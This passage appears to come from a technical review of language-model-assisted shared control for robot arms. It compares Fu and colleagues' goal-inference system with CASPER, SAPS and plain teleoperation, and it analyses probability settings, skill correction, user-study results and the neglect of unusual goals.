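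Each goal's probability is capped at 0.95, so with two goals the odds never exceed 19 to one. This limits how much evidence is needed to reverse the estimate when the operator changes their mind. If β is 1 and the operator now pushes straight toward the new goal, at right angles to the direction of the old one, each update shifts the odds by a factor of 2.7, and three updates bring them back to about even. Jain and Argall's goal-change term has much the same effect.

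The robot helps only when one goal's probability exceeds 0.8, and its commands then have a blending weight of 0.1. Only the operator can open or close the gripper. These limits make a wrong guess easy to overrule. It is less clear how such a small weight saves much steering, because according to the published formula, if the operator let go of the controls, the arm would move at only a tenth of the speed the robot commands.

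As a safeguard for novel goals, the robot does not help if the operator's input points more than 90 degrees away from the expected movement for every proposed goal, and the language model takes the mismatch into account in its next proposals. But few inputs meet this condition. If the expected movements pointed in random directions, a random input would miss all of them one time in eight with three goals and one time in 32 with five. Objects on a table often lie in roughly the same direction from the hand, which makes a complete miss even rarer. An operator who reaches past cup A for a phone is also pushing toward cup A, so the robot can still help with the cup. Zurek and colleagues' estimate of β would be a clearer warning once the hand had passed the cup, because it takes the whole path into account.

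### Skills that the operator corrects

The language model also writes the robot's skills, which are short programs built from basic functions such as "move to this pose". A program for opening the oven takes the hand's position, the oven's position and the door's angle as inputs, so it can adapt when they change. Writing code while the operator is steering would take too long, so during the task the system only looks up a finished skill with the right action and object.

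These programs often don't work well at first. When the operator completes a goal, the system records the path and reduces it to a few waypoints. If the system had no skill for that goal, the language model writes one based on the waypoints. Otherwise, the model revises the old code using the operator's path.

This takes less work from the operator than Zurek and colleagues' method, which needed five separate demonstrations of each new goal. But a single path is easier to misinterpret. If the operator went around a vase, the path alone does not show whether the detour is part of the skill. People in the user study repeated the same tasks, so the results do not show how well a corrected skill works with a different object.

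### CASPER: suggest, confirm, take over

The closest earlier system is *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Its vision-language model first lists the feasible pairs of a skill and an object, leaving out "place", for instance, when the gripper is empty. It then uses recent camera images to pick the most likely pair. Software marks the gripper on these images and draws an arrow to show its movement. If the operator moves a jar of pasta toward both a laptop and a cooking pot, the model should choose the pot even if the laptop is closer.

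CASPER checks its confidence by running the second step several times in parallel, and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The robot says the suggestion aloud, and the operator accepts or rejects it by pressing a key. If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the whole suggested step by itself and then returns control. In tests on recorded steering, removing the confidence check raised the share of wrong predictions. Accuracy improved with longer recordings of the operator's steering, but levelled off after about 100 time steps.

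Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER on a mobile robot with two arms. They fetched and poured pasta, carried a toy through a door to another table, and opened doors in different ways.

| | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Help based on the nearest object | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Bayesian filter based on distance | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

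CASPER's success rate was significantly higher than that of each other method. The two simpler methods did badly even though they received the skill from CASPER and only had to choose the object. In one recording, they chose to pour the pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had come close to it. A Bayesian filter could avoid this mistake if its starting probabilities ruled out the box for pouring. The comparison shows the value of common sense about the scene more than a weakness of Bayes' rule.

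CASPER has only eight skills and cannot learn new ones during use. Several participants found it slow. One said the robot sometimes identified the goal correctly but failed to carry it out, leaving the arm in a position that was harder to control.

### SAPS: steering a robot that already knows the goal

*SAPS* leaves out goal inference altogether. The operator states the goal in words, and $\pi_{0.5}$, a pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, starts to carry it out. The operator steps in with a joystick or gamepad when something goes wrong. There are three rules for combining the two. In one, any input gives the operator full control, and in another, the two always share control equally. The third sets the robot's share according to the angle θ between the operator's input and the network's movement:

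$$\alpha \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

| Angle | Robot's share |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 |
| 60° | 0.95 |
| 90° | 0.50 |
| 120° | 0.05 |
| 180° | 0.002 |

Under all three rules, the network has full control whenever the operator gives no input.

Thirteen people tried SAPS on a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. The network alone succeeded in 8.3% of trials and people alone in 34.5%. Together they succeeded in 64.3% to 77.4%, depending on the rule, and people had to steer less than half the time. The benefit of sharing control depends heavily on the network. When Du and colleagues split control equally between operators and a smaller network, people succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with 83% when they steered alone.

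A man with quadriplegia and a lot of experience with robot arms also tested SAPS at home. On the real arm, he was 15.5% faster with SAPS than with plain steering and equally successful with both, but he found plain steering less work and preferred it. He is only one person, but he is closer to the intended users than most participants in these studies.

SAPS can fail when the network is confidently wrong. The angle rule can also cause problems when the network and the operator are both right. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, the combined movement may run straight into it.

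### Twelve people compare the systems

Fu and colleagues compared their system with CASPER, SAPS and plain teleoperation by having 12 people use all four. The participants were 22 years old on average, and half had worked with robots before. They sat next to the arm and had 90 seconds for each task. For the two scenes with tasks familiar to the robot, Fu and colleagues gave their own system and CASPER the same library of suitable skills, and trained SAPS's network on ten demonstrations per task. The third scene had unfamiliar tasks, for which they provided no skills or training. They gave the goal only to SAPS.

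On familiar tasks, the new system succeeded more often and took less time than CASPER or SAPS. On unfamiliar ones, it reached 100% success by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS. That comparison favours the new system, because only its users repeated the unfamiliar tasks three times and could improve with practice. On the first attempt, the robot had no skills, so the operator had to steer it through the whole task.

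Plain teleoperation is the more informative comparison. Success and total time were similar with both systems, so the benefit of the new one was that people spent less time steering. They evidently valued this, since 11 of the 12 preferred the new system and the other preferred plain teleoperation. They also rated the two about equally intuitive.

Participants complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Its confidence check measures whether the model's answers agree with each other, and they can agree even when all of them are wrong. Suppose a misleading scene gives each answer a 90% chance of being the same wrong goal. If four of five answers have to agree, CASPER will suggest that goal 92% of the time. The operator has to respond to each wrong suggestion, whereas a wrong guess by the new system only pulls the arm slightly.

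CASPER may also have been at a disadvantage in the 2026 study because it ran on GPT-OSS-120B, which processes only text, so it presumably had to work from descriptions of the scene. Liu and colleagues had run it on GPT-4o, which can interpret the marked-up camera images.

Some of the 12 people said SAPS "often resisted their inputs", and eight ranked it last. Fu and colleagues do not specify which of SAPS's three rules they used. The angle rule would explain the complaint, because it gives an operator who pushes 60 degrees away from the network's movement only 5% of the control.

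### Common goals crowd out unusual ones

The coverage estimate describes what the language model tends to propose, which may not include what the operator wants. Fu and colleagues mention putting a sponge in the microwave as a valid but unlikely goal, and some people heat a damp sponge to disinfect it. If the model proposes this goal 5% of the time, the goal has only a 26% chance of coming up at least twice in 20 proposals and staying on the list. At 2%, the chance is 6%. If the model never proposes it, the estimated coverage can still be 100%.

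An unusual goal on the list starts with a low probability. Suppose "clean the plate" starts at 0.9 and "put the sponge in the microwave" at 0.1. The robot is then confident enough to help with the plate before the operator has given any input. If the directions to the plate and the microwave are at right angles and β is 1, it takes four updates in favour of the microwave to raise that goal's probability above 0.8, compared with two if both goals had started equal. The delay is longer when the two movements are similar. If their cosines are 1 and 0.9, it takes 36 updates instead of 14.

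Fast proposals have the same weakness in a word puzzle from *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024). The puzzle is the block-stacking task Block Words without a list of possible words. A simple model of letter sequences proposes words that would complete the current stack, and a version of SIPS checks whether the moves make sense for each. When the word was "chump", two particles were usually not enough to find it before the last move, because "jump" and "hump" came up more readily, and most people missed it too. A method that checked every possible word gave "chump" a noticeable probability two moves earlier, but it took 7.3 seconds per move. The faster method took less than one second per move and was about as accurate overall.

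Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also correct for how readily a goal comes up, by dividing each particle's weight by the probability of proposing its goal. Fu and colleagues instead use how often each goal is proposed as its starting probability. With the correction, the plate and the microwave would start with equal probability if the operator was equally likely to want either. But someone would have to estimate how likely the operator is to want each one, and there is no kitchen equivalent of a dictionary of word frequencies. The operator's history could help, for example if they disinfect the sponge every evening. A simpler option is to flatten the proposal frequencies, which made the word-puzzle model more similar to people. Taking the fourth root of each frequency would reduce odds of nine to one to 1.7 to one. Neither correction helps with a goal that the model never proposes.

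More proposals may not help much either. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) describes limited diversity as a central failing of language models, whose repeated answers tend to resemble each other. High estimated coverage may therefore only reflect repetition. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found a lot of repetition in about 1.1 million poems from 16 models, but also rare and original results, especially in response to unusual prompts. It recommends explicitly asking for unique content. An assistant could likewise use some of its requests to ask for unusual goals, although a longer list would also make it more likely that a wrong goal fits the operator's input by chance.

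Training on unusual goals may also help. *Visual Intention Grounding for Egocentric Assistants*, a 2025 paper on finding the object a person needs, added uncommon intentions to the training data of a vision-language model. The model's precision on such intentions rose from 33.0% to 40.9%, but most of the errors remained.

The language model also can't propose a goal for an object missing from its description of the scene. Fu and colleagues attached printed markers to the objects so that recognition errors would not affect the comparison. A video shows the system working without markers, but the study does not measure how often it would overlook an object in that case.

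Fu and colleagues chose the settings by hand, including the 0.95 for coverage, the 0.8 for giving help and the 90-degree limit, and they report no tests of other values. The settings also depend on each other. Doubling β halves the number of updates needed to reach 0.8, so the robot would start to help on weaker evidence. A language model's output tendencies are a doubtful basis for these probabilities, and nobody has checked whether the probabilities are calibrated.

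Most of the experiments that Hagenow and colleagues surveyed lasted less than an hour, too short to show effects that would take months to appear. They warn that people may change their habits to suit the robot, for instance by drinking more coffee because it makes coffee well and tea badly. An assistant that mostly proposes common goals could have a similar effect. If it then used the operator's history to estimate what they want, each coffee they chose would increase the probability it assigned to coffee the next time.
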